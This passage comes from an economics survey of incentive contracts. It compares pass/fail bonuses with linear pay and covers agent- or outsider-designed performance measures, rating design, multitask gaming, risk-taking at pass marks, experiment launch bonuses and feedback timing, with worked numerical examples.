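No other contract can make the variance of pay fall faster than rate K. To deter shirking, the principal must pay less for the results that shirkers typically produce. Workers sometimes produce these results too, with a probability that falls at rate K, and the pay they lose when this happens doesn't shrink as n grows. Varying pay among likelier results would make the variance fall more slowly, so good contracts pay nearly the same wage for all the results that workers usually produce.

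Frick and colleagues also show that when optimal contracts converge as n grows, they converge to a binary contract with the most lenient pass mark. This contract pays the minimum wage to an agent who fails, whereas the binary contracts in their main proof achieve the same rate with a milder penalty.

### Linear pay

Under linear pay, the agent earns a fixed amount for each signal value, such as a piece rate for each test passed. The wages of an agent who works therefore vary even across ordinary results. With n tests, each one adds a gamble of size 1/n with variance proportional to 1/n², so the total variance is proportional to 1/n. Frick and colleagues prove that the excess cost of linear pay can't fall faster than 1/n, so with enough data binary pay is always cheaper in their model.

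They work out an example to see how much data "enough" is. Each signal is normal with a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 after work or 0 after shirking. The agent's utility is u(w) = 1 − e^(−ηw), with a risk aversion η of 0.1, and work costs c = 0.8 in utility. The first-best cost is about 16.1. For a bonus that the agent gets if his average signal is above zero, the excess cost is at most

(2c/η) · e^(−n/2) / (1 − c − 2e^(−n/2)).

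For the best linear contract, it is exactly

(ln(1 − c))² / (2ηn).

The bound assumes a pass mark of 0, the mean signal after shirking, although the paper's graph of the example uses a slightly stricter mark of 0.1. Calculating the same contract's cost directly shows that the bound is loose.

| Signals | Pass mark 0, upper bound | Pass mark 0, actual | Pass mark 0.5, actual | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
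| 5 | 37 | 0.80 | 8.6 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The lenient bonus is cheaper than linear pay once there are three or more signals, but with two it costs 10.9, compared with 6.5 for linear pay. With 10 signals, a pass mark of 0.5, halfway between the two means, is still worse than linear pay. A principal who isn't sure where to put the pass mark may therefore prefer linear pay unless she has a lot of data.

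The lenient bonus also requires the agent to pay a penalty for failing. With 10 signals, the agent receives 16.2 after a pass and pays 5.9 after a fail.

### Severe but rare punishments

An older method can get close to the first-best cost with hardly any data. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, gave conditions under which contracts based on observable results come arbitrarily close to the first-best. As Frick and colleagues describe his construction, the principal punishes the agent extremely severely for results that are far more likely when the agent shirks than when the agent works. This requires wages to have no lower limit and some results, however rare, to be almost conclusive evidence of shirking.

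In the normal example, suppose the principal sees one signal and fines the agent about 148 if it is below −5. An agent who works would pay this fine about once in a billion times, and one who shirks about once in 3.5 million. The agent hates the fine so much that even this small difference makes him work. The excess cost is 0.14, and with linear pay the principal would need more than 90 signals to get it that low.

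This depends on how much the agent would dislike a loss he will almost certainly never suffer, and on a court that would enforce it. The lower limit on wages in Frick and colleagues' model rules out such a loss. Their contracts use a moderate penalty that a shirker would be likely to suffer, so the incentive comes from detecting shirking reliably. With any fixed pass mark above a shirker's average result, the probability that a shirker fails approaches 1 as the number of observations, n, grows.

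### Ranking measures by their divergence

Because K determines how fast the excess cost falls, a principal with enough data should choose the measure with the highest K. Frick and colleagues show that this holds whatever the agent's utility function. The cost of effort matters only because it determines which alternatives are less costly to the agent than the effort the principal wants.

They compare a measure that fails 1% of workers and passes 20% of shirkers with one that fails 20% of workers and passes 1% of shirkers. The first has a K of about 3.2 and the second about 1.5, so the second needs roughly twice as much data. The first is better because false negatives (workers who fail) are rare, which makes a fail strong evidence of shirking. For the same reason, the earlier lenient test (0.51) ranks above the strict one (0.37).

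Kim's comparison of score distributions does not rank Frick and colleagues' two measures. When it does rank one measure strictly above another, K gives the same ranking. K is also specific to incentives, since an observer who only wanted to know whether the agent had worked would eventually learn equally fast from either of Frick and colleagues' measures.

### When the agent keeps a surplus

So far, the minimum wage has been low enough for the participation constraint to bind. Suppose instead that a shirker who gets only the minimum wage is at least as well off as someone who refuses the job. The agent then keeps a surplus, as in the first section, and the first-best cost becomes the minimum wage plus enough to compensate the agent for working. Binary contracts still approach this cost as fast as any contract can, but the rate is lower than before and the best pass mark is stricter.

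False positives now matter as much as false negatives, because every shirker who passes raises the surplus that a worker must get. The best pass mark makes the two error rates fall equally fast. Their common rate is the Chernoff distance,

min over ν of max{KL(ν, p₀), KL(ν, p₁)},

where KL(ν, p) is the divergence of ν from p. The minimising distribution ν is equally far from the results of work and those of shirking.

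In the normal example, the rate falls from 1/2 to 1/8, so the principal needs about four times as much data for the same improvement. The best pass mark approaches 0.5 instead of 0. With a minimum wage of zero, a pass mark of 0 wouldn't work because half of all shirkers would pass. The bonus would have to be worth 1.6 in utility, but no amount of money gives this agent more than 1. With 20 signals and a pass mark of 0.5, the excess cost is 0.88. For the repeated test, the rate falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and the best pass mark approaches 73% of the tests instead of 50%.

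The Chernoff distance treats the two kinds of error symmetrically, so swapping a measure's two error rates leaves its distance unchanged. Precise bad news therefore loses its advantage in this comparison. If there are more than two effort levels, only the test against the least costly level needs the stricter mark, because that level determines the surplus. The tests against the others should remain as lenient as possible.

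These results require a risk-averse agent. If the agent is risk-neutral, the pass mark hardly matters when he can pay large enough fines, and it should be as strict as possible when he has limited liability. For example, with limited liability, 20 tests and two effort levels, the principal should pay a bonus of about 8.2c only for passing all 20 tests, which 12% of workers would manage.

### Small reductions in effort

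The exponential rate also depends on the agent having a finite list of options. Suppose he can choose any probability of passing each test between 0.5 and 0.9, with the effort required rising steadily from 0 to 1. With the pass mark of 10 out of 20, he would choose about 0.65. He would still get the bonus about 95% of the time, with less than half the effort that 0.9 requires.

This problem is foreseeable from the theorem, because K shrinks quickly as the alternatives get closer to the desired effort. K is only 0.0005 for an agent who lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.89. Frick and colleagues note that with continuous effort even the best contract would no longer converge exponentially, and they leave that case open.

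*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for people paid to judge which of two AI-written answers is better. An annotator chooses what share of the pairs to judge carefully and labels the rest at random. The company asks the annotator to label n pairs twice and counts how often the two labels agree.

Suppose the company pays a bonus if enough labels agree. A little more care then affects the annotator's chance of a bonus only if their quality is close to the pass mark. As n grows, the range of quality in which care matters shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the pass mark is far below the quality the company wants, the annotator lowers quality until it is just above the mark. The company therefore has to set the mark close to the quality it wants, where a careful annotator has a real chance of failing.

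Under linear pay, each agreement is worth the same amount, so extra care pays off at every level of quality. Liu and colleagues find that the company's loss compared with observing quality directly is of the order of

1/√(I·n·log n) for a binary contract and 1/(I·n) for a linear one.

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in quality affects each check. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter of its original size under linear pay, but only to about 44% under binary pay. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/(I·n), although some non-linear contracts may have a smaller loss at the same rate.

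The two studies therefore give opposite advice for different jobs. A lenient bonus suits work where the agent has few realistic options and they can be told apart using the data, such as doing an inspection or skipping it. If the agent can cut effort by small amounts, linear pay makes better use of the data.

The convergence rate also depends on how often the agent can change his effort. Frick and colleagues extend their model to an agent who can do so T times, with n/T signals after each choice. The rate is then K/T, because an agent who shirks in only one period affects only that period's signals. A binary contract still converges as fast as any other if it requires the agent to pass a lenient test in every period. But if he can adjust his effort as often as signals arrive, a single lapse leaves too little evidence for a test to detect it.

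### Do firms set lenient pass marks?

The theory predicts that nearly every agent who works properly will get the bonus. Some evidence comes from *The Role of Bonus Pay in Salesforce Compensation Plans* (Joseph and Kalwani, 1998), a survey of firms and salespeople about how bonuses affect performance and turnover. According to Frick and colleagues, when asked how selectively they awarded bonuses, firms most often chose the least selective option, paying them to 75–100% of workers.

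That answer fits a lenient pass mark better than the rarely paid bonuses that are optimal when observations are expensive and limited liability binds. But the evidence is weak, because a high pass rate shows that few workers fail, not how many shirkers would pass. With plenty of data, even the stricter mark for agents with a surplus would pass nearly everyone who works. Salespeople can also reduce their effort by small amounts, and lenient bonuses work badly in that case. Firms might have other reasons for paying most of their staff a bonus, such as keeping them from leaving. A better test would be whether firms with more data per worker set more lenient pass marks, and whether they do so mainly in jobs where partial effort is hard to get away with.

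## When the agent or an outsider chooses the measure

So far, the principal has chosen both the measure and the pay. But footballers and chief executives negotiate over their own performance indicators, schools decide how to grade their students, and online platforms decide how to rate sellers. If the principal still sets the pay for each outcome, a measure with two outcomes is still enough in the main models. If a market instead pays the agent based on what it infers from the measure, the designer sometimes needs three or more outcomes.

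### An agent who writes the test

*Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) studies a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. The agent first commits to a measure, which can be any signal of output, however noisy. The principal then offers a contract that depends only on that signal, and the agent chooses how hard to work.

In their simplest example, a success is worth 1 to the principal. Work always produces a success, and shirking produces one with probability 0.5. Suppose work costs the agent 0.1. If the principal sees output, she can get the agent to work by paying a bonus w for success, where w − 0.1 ≥ 0.5w. The smallest such bonus is 0.2, which leaves her 0.8 and gives the agent 0.1 after the cost of effort.

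Now suppose the agent designs a test that passes every success and 60% of failures. A shirker passes it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the bonus must be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The principal keeps 0.5 and the agent gets 0.4.

| Failures that pass | Shirkers who pass | Bonus needed | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
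| 60% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 85% | 0.67 (she won't pay it) | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent profits from false positives, which a principal would want to remove. He doesn't add more because the principal can always pay nothing and collect 0.5 on average from a shirker. At a false positive rate of 60% she is just willing to pay the bonus, and at 70% she gives up on motivating him. As long as he works, the two share 0.9, so in this example the test only moves money between them.

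### Why the agent needs only pass and fail

Suppose the agent picks a measure with many grades, and the principal's best contract pays w(s) after grade s. Let W be the highest of these wages. The agent could instead propose a pass-fail test in which grade s passes with probability w(s)/W. If the principal pays a bonus of W for a pass, every effort level earns him the same expected pay as before, so she can get the same effort at the same cost. Every other effort level costs her at least as much as before, because the test is a garbling of the grades, so she still wants the same effort.

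The proof needs a risk-neutral agent, but it works for any number of effort levels because the test preserves the expected pay from every level at once.

With more than two effort levels, hiding information can make the work more efficient. In another example from Mahzoon and colleagues, output is worth 0, 1 or 2, and the agent chooses no, moderate or high effort.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Expected output | Total surplus | Principal gets if she sees output | Principal gets under the agent's test |
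|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| High | 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

A principal who sees output pays for moderate effort because it costs her 0.15 on average, while high effort would create more surplus but cost her 0.49. The test the agent chooses passes 49% of outputs worth 2, 18% of those worth 1 and 33% of those worth 0. The pass rate is lowest for outputs worth 1 because they are the typical result of moderate effort. Under this test, moderate effort costs the principal 0.65 and high effort 0.85, so she now prefers high effort. The agent gets 0.55 instead of 0.05.

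Here, the agent takes all the surplus beyond the 0.8 that the principal could get without paying anyone. He can do so whenever he can construct a pass with the right score against every alternative effort. Each score has to equal the cost the agent would save by switching to that alternative, divided by the extra output from the best effort compared with no effort. In the example, the scores are 0.3/0.85 against no effort and 0.2/0.85 against moderate effort. Such a pass leaves the agent equally well off at every effort level, so the principal bears all the differences in effort cost and wants the effort with the largest total surplus.

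If output reveals effort almost perfectly, the agent can always construct this pass, since he can blur precise data however he likes. If output is noisy, he may not be able to. Mahzoon and colleagues give an example in which output lies between 0 and 1, with density 3ax^(3a−1) at effort a, and effort costs him a²/2. The agent's best test has a pass mark of 0.45. It leads to an effort of 0.27, less than 60% of the first-best level, and to payoffs of 0.345 for the principal and 0.068 for the agent. If the principal could pay for output directly, she would reward only results close to 1. Effort would be about 0.35, and the payoffs would be 0.39 for her and 0.062 for the agent. Compared with that case, the agent's control over the measure raises his payoff by less than 0.01 and lowers hers by more than 0.04.

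Mahzoon and colleagues suggest that bargaining power may explain some differences between player contracts in different sports. American football contracts list many detailed measures, while English football contracts often depend on a coarse one, such as whether a player scores at least a certain number of goals. Clubs compete harder for players in English football, so players there may have more say. They call this a casual observation, and the two sports also differ in how easy it is to measure a player's contribution.

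### An agent who designs the work

Some agents can shape the output itself. An entrepreneur, for example, chooses a product and a business model before asking a venture capitalist for money. Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal technology design*, let a risk-neutral agent with limited liability design his technology, meaning what each probability distribution of output between 0 and 1 will cost him. The principal sees the technology and then offers a wage that depends on output. Designing the technology is free, and the agent could choose one that always produces an output of 1 at no cost. He doesn't, because the principal would then have no reason to pay him.

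The agent does best with a project that either succeeds completely or fails completely. Any technology can be turned into such a project by replacing each output x with a lottery that gives 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. Expected output stays the same, but the result contains less information about what the agent did, so the principal must pay more to motivate him. If this becomes so expensive that she would give up, the agent can reduce his own cost of producing the output she wanted until she is willing to pay for it again. Either way, he ends up at least as well off as before.

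The best such project follows from a short calculation. Let C(μ) be the agent's cost of succeeding with probability μ. A bonus b leads him to choose μ so that C′(μ) = b, which leaves the principal with μ(1 − C′(μ)). Suppose she strictly preferred the final μ to some lower probability with a positive marginal cost. The agent could then make that lower stretch of work cheaper without changing her choice, and so reduce his total cost. At the optimum she must therefore get the same amount π throughout this range, which gives

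C′(μ) = 1 − π/μ for μ above π, and zero below.

The agent succeeds for certain and gets −π ln π. This is largest at π = 1/e, where e is the constant 2.718.... The principal and the agent then each get 1/e, or about 0.37, and the bonus is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The remaining 0.26 of output is used up by effort that the agent made necessary only to raise his pay.

Garrett and colleagues also show that if the principal gets π, no technology can give the agent more than −π ln π, which is 0.35 when π = 0.5. The agent who wrote his own test got 0.4 while the principal got 0.5, which was possible only because she could not pay according to output. When the agent is risk averse, all-or-nothing projects remain optimal, but the two sides no longer get 1/e each.

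### What an outsider can bring about

A regulator or a platform may control what the principal learns. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study which divisions of the surplus such an outsider can achieve when the principal then offers the contract that is best for her.

Suppose the bare minimum of work costs the agent 0.1 and earns the principal 0.5, proper work costs 0.3 and earns 1, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The principal can always get 0.4 by paying a flat 0.1 for the bare minimum, so the expected payment for proper work can't exceed 0.6. It also can't fall below 0.3, because the agent can always refuse. Babichenko and colleagues prove that these are the only limits when the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, so an outsider who chooses the measure can set the expected payment anywhere in that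 range.

The outsider needs only a pass/fail test. To achieve a payment of s, the outsider sets the test to pass everyone who does the wanted work (or anything costlier) and a share 1 − 0.2/s of those who do less, where 0.2 is the cost saved by doing the bare minimum. The agent's surplus is zero if the test passes a third of those who do less, and 0.3 if it passes two-thirds.

Two signals are also enough for a risk-averse agent if each extra unit of money eventually adds very little utility. The outsider can then also bring about outcomes that waste some of the surplus, by designing a test that the wanted work sometimes fails, which makes the agent's pay risky. These results assume that the outsider can make the test depend on the agent's action itself. An outsider who sees only noisy output, like the agent in Mahzoon and colleagues' model, has less freedom in designing the test.

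### When a market sets the reward

A school issues grades, but employers set graduates' pay based on what they infer from those grades. The reward for each grade therefore depends on which students receive it, so a designer cannot choose a test first and then attach any bonus to it.

Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, begin with a school that wants to place a student. A firm hires the student if it thinks the chance that he is skilled is at least one half. A student who works becomes skilled with probability 0.3, and one who shirks never does. If students were certain to work, the school would give the good grade to every skilled student and to 3/7 of the unskilled ones. The firm would then be just willing to hire students with the good grade, and 60% of students would get jobs.

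If work costs the student 0.2 (and a job is worth 1), this grading is too generous to motivate him. When a share g of unskilled students get the good grade, he works only if

0.3 + 0.7g − 0.2 ≥ g,

so g can be at most 1/3. Placements fall to 53%, and the firm gains because 9 out of 16 students with the good grade are now skilled. Two grades are still enough, because the firm has only two possible actions. The school can merge all the grades that lead to a job offer, and all those that don't, without changing anyone's incentives.

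Three grades can be better when the student and the school want different things from employers. Suppose the student's effort, a, is his probability of becoming skilled and gives him disutility 4a³/3. Employers pay him in proportion to how likely they think he is to be skilled, while the school cares only about how many students employers consider at least 60% likely to be skilled. Boleslavsky and Kim's solution for this kind of problem gives the following results.

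| Grading | Students who become skilled | Students who reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 50% | 50% |
| Best two grades | 32% | 53.4% |
| Best three grades | 37.5% | 54.6% |

Under the best two-grade scheme, the school gives the good grade to as many unskilled students as the 60% bar allows, which weakens the incentive to work. The three-grade scheme still gives 43% of students a grade like this, but it adds a top grade, which goes to 12% of students, all of them skilled. The chance of getting the top grade strengthens the incentive to work, so more students become skilled.

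### How many signals a designer could need

A general argument limits the number of signals in problems like this. Suppose there are N possible states, such as skilled and unskilled. After each signal, the receiver's belief assigns a probability to each state. These beliefs, averaged over all signals, must equal the true probabilities of the states. This gives N equations for the probabilities of the signals, including the requirement that they sum to one.

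As in the earlier argument about the number of bonuses, a designer who uses more than N signals can shift probability between them until one has probability zero, without violating any equation or lowering her payoff. Repeating this leaves at most N signals.

An incentive constraint requires one more average to stay fixed, so it raises the limit to N + 1 signals, which is three for a school with skilled and unskilled students. Boleslavsky and Kim note that each further constraint of this form can raise the limit by one. Many problems need fewer signals than the limit allows.

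The same count of constraints explains why Georgiadis and Szentes' model of costly observation has at most three outcomes. The three constraints are that the probabilities of the scores sum to one, the average score is zero, and the incentive constraint holds. Their condition on the agent's risk aversion then reduces three outcomes to two through concavification. In Mahzoon and colleagues' model, extra effort levels add constraints but no signals, because a single bonus can replace any set of wages.

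### When full disclosure is best

*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) studies an intermediary, such as an online platform, that sees a noisy indicator of a seller's effort and wants to maximise that effort. Buyers see only the intermediary's rating and pay what they expect the product to be worth. The paper considers only ratings under which a seller's pay never falls as the indicator rises, since sellers could otherwise hide good results.

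When the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, the intermediary should reveal the indicator in full. The seller's incentive is the covariance between pay and the score, and the score rises with the indicator. If a rating pools several values of the indicator, buyers pay an average of what they would have paid for each value. Pay then varies less with the score, which weakens the incentive. A pass/fail rating therefore does worse than full disclosure.

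The answer changes if effort makes extreme results more likely, as it may in research. Very bad results can then also indicate effort, so the intermediary should pool everything below some level and reveal the rest. Suppose the indicator is normal with both mean and standard deviation equal to effort a, buyers value the product at the indicator, and effort costs a²/2. Full disclosure leads to an effort of 1. Saeedi and Shourideh find that pooling the lowest 56% of results maximizes effort, raising it to about 1.22. But total surplus is highest at an effort of 1, so this rating is worthwhile only if effort has benefits that buyers don't pay for. If effort makes results more consistent, as in maintenance work, the intermediary should pool the best results instead.

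Full disclosure can also fail to maximise effort because the market's expectations affect how it interprets results. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) studies an agent whom the market pays according to his perceived ability. It shows that full disclosure maximises effort if higher effort makes good output more likely, good output suggests high ability, and effort makes output more informative about ability.

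Rodina also gives an example that violates the last condition. A success raises the agent's pay by 2 if the market expects medium effort, but only by 1 if it expects low or high effort. With full disclosure, the agent would choose high effort if the market expected medium effort, and low effort if it expected high effort, so only low effort is stable. When the market expects medium effort, a slightly noisy measure, such as one that records one success in seven as a failure, reduces the reward to 1.5. That is enough to make medium effort worthwhile, but not high effort.

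### When a minimum standard works better

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) finds that a pass/fail rating can lead to higher average quality than full disclosure if the agent controls quality exactly and privately knows his own ability. An agent with ability θ can produce quality q at a cost of c(q)/θ, and the market pays him an amount equal to the quality it expects. The principal chooses only the rating and wants to maximize average quality.

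Suppose c(q) = q²/2 and abilities are uniform between 1 and 2. With full disclosure, each agent chooses a quality equal to his ability, so average quality is 1.5. If a certificate instead shows only whether quality is at least 2, nobody has a reason to exceed that standard, so the market pays 2 for a pass and nothing for a fail. Quality 2 costs the least able agent exactly 2, so even he is willing to pass, and average quality rises to 2.

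The standard works because an agent would earn nothing for producing a quality of 1.5. Nobody chooses 1.5 in equilibrium, so the market never has to price it fairly. In Saeedi and Shourideh's model, however, luck can produce any result, so a rating that lowers the pay for one result must raise it for another.

Pass/fail is the best of all ratings if higher abilities are at least as common as lower ones throughout the range. If most agents have low ability, the principal should set a standard that everyone can meet and reveal quality above it, because able agents would otherwise stop at the standard. With the same costs and a standard of 2, an agent with ability 4 produces quality 4 if the rating reveals it and 2 if it doesn't. Revealing quality only above a standard, known as lower censorship, is the best of all ratings for many common distributions of ability, including any with a log-concave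 density.

Xiao finds that randomising improves on every deterministic rating if higher abilities are rarer than lower ones and middling ability is especially scarce. For example, a certifier could fail all products below the standard, give every other product a seal, and publish a detailed assessment of only some of them. A product that only just meets the standard then gains from sharing a seal with better ones, so the certifier can set a higher standard without driving out the least able producers. The most able producers invest more because an assessment might set them apart. Producers of middling ability have less incentive to invest, but this matters little if there are few of them.

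## Gaming, risk-taking and repeated effort

In most of the models so far, the agent decides how hard to work and then waits for the result. Many agents can also neglect whatever the principal doesn't measure, gamble to get over a pass mark, move results from one period to another, or stop working once they know they have passed.

### When the test covers only part of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom study an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can't measure. If effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

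Suppose a call-centre agent's test measures speed but not care. If he gets a flat wage, he does the modest amount of work he doesn't mind doing and divides it between speed and care as the principal asks.

| Agent's choice | Cost to the agent | Chance of passing | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest effort, both tasks | 0 | 50% | 2c |
| Modest effort, speed only | 0 | 60% | c |
| Full effort, both tasks | c | 70% | 6c |
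| Full effort, speed only | c | 90% | 4c |

The principal prefers full effort on both tasks, but no bonus for passing can produce it, because the same effort spent on speed alone passes more often. The score of a pass, comparing balanced work with full effort on speed alone, is 1 − 0.9/0.7 = −0.29, so a pass is evidence against balanced work. Even a tiny bonus makes the agent neglect care. To get full effort on speed, the principal needs a bonus of c/(0.9 − 0.6) = 3.33c, which costs 3c on average and leaves her with c, compared with 2c under a flat wage.

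The speed test is informative about effort, yet the best contract ignores it. This result depends on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus. If he did nothing for a flat wage, the principal would reward speed alone. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that one agent does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. If the principal can measure care as well, she can return to the weighted index of scores described earlier, with a single pass mark.

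### Hiding what counts

Even if the principal measures every task, an agent who knows the weights can concentrate on the task he finds easier. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines whether the principal should keep the weights secret. In its model, pay is linear in performance on two tasks, and only the agent knows which one he finds easier.

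For example, an agent with square-root utility has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. He produces 1.1 units an hour on the easier task and 1 unit an hour on the other. If the contract pays 0.5 for each unit of either, he spends all his time on the easier task and earns 5.5. Suppose the contract instead pays 1 for each unit of only one task, chosen by a coin toss after he has finished. The average reward per unit is the same, but he risks earning nothing if he neglects the task that turns out to count, so he spends 5.2 hours on the easier task and 4.8 on the other, and earns either 5.76 or 4.76.

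A risk-neutral agent would ignore the coin and still put all his time into the easier task. Opacity works only because the agent dislikes risk, and the principal has to compensate him for whatever risk remains. Here the compensation costs almost nothing because the two possible payments are close together. But if the agent produced 2 units an hour on his easier task, he would spend 6.7 hours on it and earn either 13.3 or 3.3. That lottery pays 8.3 on average but is worth only 7.5 to him.

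Ederer and colleagues likewise find that opaque schemes lead to more balanced effort but impose more risk for each unit of effort. They find opacity most useful when the tasks are strong complements for the principal, the agent only slightly prefers one of them, and he is quite risk averse. Opacity is also more useful when errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated.

This comparison is with linear pay, but a principal who isn't limited to linear contracts could openly base pay on the smaller of the two outputs. The agent in the example would then produce 5.24 units of each without a lottery. Requiring a pass on both tasks has a similar effect and needs only two payment levels.

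### Gambling at the pass mark

Suppose an agent earns a bonus if his output reaches 10, and he is on track for 8. If he plays safe, he gets no bonus. If he instead takes a gamble that leaves him with 10 four times in five and with 0 otherwise, his average output is still 8, but he has an 80% chance of the bonus.

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) adds such gambles to the standard model. The agent chooses his effort, privately sees an intermediate output, and can then add any noise that leaves the average unchanged. For example, a portfolio manager might switch to riskier investments late in the year, or a chief executive about to miss an earnings target might cut maintenance, which usually makes earnings look better but occasionally leads to a large loss.

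When the agent can gamble freely, its expected pay follows the lowest concave curve on or above the contract's pay schedule. For a fixed bonus, this curve rises in a straight line from zero output to the pass mark and is flat after that, so the bonus works like a commission with a cap.

This can be expensive. In the earlier example with output between 0 and 60c, a bonus of 20c for output above 53.2c had an expected cost of 2.25c. If the agent can gamble, he gets the bonus 56% of the time and the expected cost rises to 11.1c. The incentive is then stronger than necessary, so the principal could cut the bonus to about 11c, but she would still pay 6.1c on average. A commission of 20% on all output costs 6c and gives the agent no reason to gamble. The debt contract, under which he keeps everything above 42.8c, also becomes more expensive. He would stake his whole output on reaching 60c, and the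 expected cost would rise from 2.47c to 8.6c.

Barron and colleagues prove that the principal can always do at least as well by deterring all gambles. She can offer the concave curve directly, which gives the agent the same expected utility at every intermediate output and therefore the same incentive to work. If either side dislikes risk, she gains by removing the gamble. A risk-neutral agent with limited liability should get linear pay. The principal would prefer to concentrate his pay on the best results, and linear pay is the closest she can get without encouraging gambles.

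To deter a risk-averse agent from gambling, the contract must make his utility, rather than his wage, concave in output. How much this costs the principal depends on which constraint binds. With limited liability, square-root utility and the uniform scores used earlier, the cheapest contract that deters gambling makes utility proportional to output and has an expected wage of 48c². When the agent can't gamble, the expected wage is 27c² under the best pass/fail scheme and 24c² under the finest grading. With a binding participation constraint and unrestricted deductions, the standard wage rule already makes utility linear in output in this example, so deterring gambling costs the principal nothing extra. The threat of gambling does rule out pass/fail pay, which would otherwise be only slightly more expensive than the standard rule.

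If adding risk is burdensome for the agent, the best contract can reward high output more than proportionally, and it approaches a linear contract as that burden shrinks. Pass/fail pay remains safe if the agent cannot gamble, for instance because a part he makes either works or doesn't.

### A bonus for passing an experiment

Software firms often test a new feature on some of their users and launch it only if the measured improvement is statistically significant. An engineer who gets a bonus for each launch may propose weak features, hoping that one will pass by luck. At the usual threshold, a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time.

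In *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to pay such an engineer. They take the launch threshold as given, since firms usually set one for all projects, and ask how to combine a launch bonus with a share of the feature's long-run value. A cap limits the engineer's share of the loss if the feature proves harmful. With a known probability, the feature has a default value that the firm and the engineer both know. Otherwise it has an alternative value that only the engineer knows. The firm wants a contract that guarantees it the largest possible fraction of the surplus whatever the alternative value is.

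If the default value is zero, the best contract pays only a launch bonus. In a version of the paper's numerical example, the alternative value has a probability of 60%, and an experiment costs 0.75, of which the engineer bears 15%. The experiment is then worthwhile if the alternative value is at least 2.0. A bonus of 2.6 times the engineer's cost makes him just willing to test a feature at that threshold. He won't test a worthless feature, because a 2.5% chance of the bonus covers less than a tenth of his cost. The bonus would have to be 40 times his cost to make testing a worthless feature pay off for him.

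This contract guarantees the firm 92% of the surplus, while sharing the feature's value in proportion to the two sides' costs guarantees 85%. A better feature raises the expected bonus only by raising the chance of a launch. With a value share, a better feature also raises the payment after a launch, so the firm gives away more.

The launch bonus works less well if the default value is high enough to justify the experiment by itself. The experiment is then still worth running when the alternative is very harmful, because such an alternative almost never passes. A moderately harmful alternative passes more often, which can make the experiment a bad idea. But the bonus pays the engineer more in the moderate case, so the firm must make him bear some of the loss to deter him from testing. According to Liu and colleagues, no contract leads to the right experiments if the cap on his losses is too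 low. With a higher cap, the only contract that works combines a bonus with a share of the value, and with a still higher cap, it uses the value share alone.

### Silence first, then full transparency

A pass mark can also work less well when the agent sees his results along the way. In the earlier example, requiring 10 passes out of 20 tests came very close to the first-best cost when the agent chose his effort once. If he takes the tests one at a time and sees each result, an agent who works reaches 10 passes after about 11 tests and then has no reason to work on the other nine. An agent who can no longer reach 10 passes also stops working. The principal can prevent both problems by hiding the results, but may then need to offer a larger reward.

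Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, work out when a principal should withhold feedback from an agent. The agent works towards a single success that only the principal can see. The paper's example is a junior associate in a professional partnership, where success means clear evidence that the associate has the skills to be a partner. The firm cares about billable hours, so it would like the associate to keep working after a success. Both sides are risk neutral, and the firm can't impose fines. It commits in advance to a reward for success at each date and to a rule for what it will tell the associate.

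The best policy has at most two phases. During the first, which ends at a time t*, the firm reveals nothing and the agent works throughout. From then until the final date T, it tells him as soon as he succeeds, and he stops. The rewards are

c/λ(T) + c·F(t*)/f(t*) for a success in the silent phase, and c/λ(T) for a later one.

Here c is the agent's cost per unit of time, F(t) is the probability of success within t units of work, f is its density, and λ = f/(1 − F) is the rate of success for an agent who hasn't succeeded yet. The model assumes this rate never rises.

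Suppose the rate is always 1, so success takes one unit of time on average. Let work cost the agent 0.2 per unit of time and be worth 1 to the firm, and let the deadline be very distant.

| Policy | Expected work | Expected reward | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Silence throughout, best length (1.61) | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Silence for 1.39, then transparency | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

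By the end of the silent phase, a working agent has succeeded with probability 75%. He doesn't know whether he has, so from his point of view a little more work is only a quarter as likely to bring a first success as it would be if he knew he hadn't. The reward must therefore be 0.8 instead of 0.2. The firm also has to offer 0.8 from the start, because the agent would otherwise pause and wait until success paid more. Silence at a late date raises the reward at every earlier date, so the silent phase should come first. Silence is worthwhile only if work costs the agent less than half of what the work is worth.

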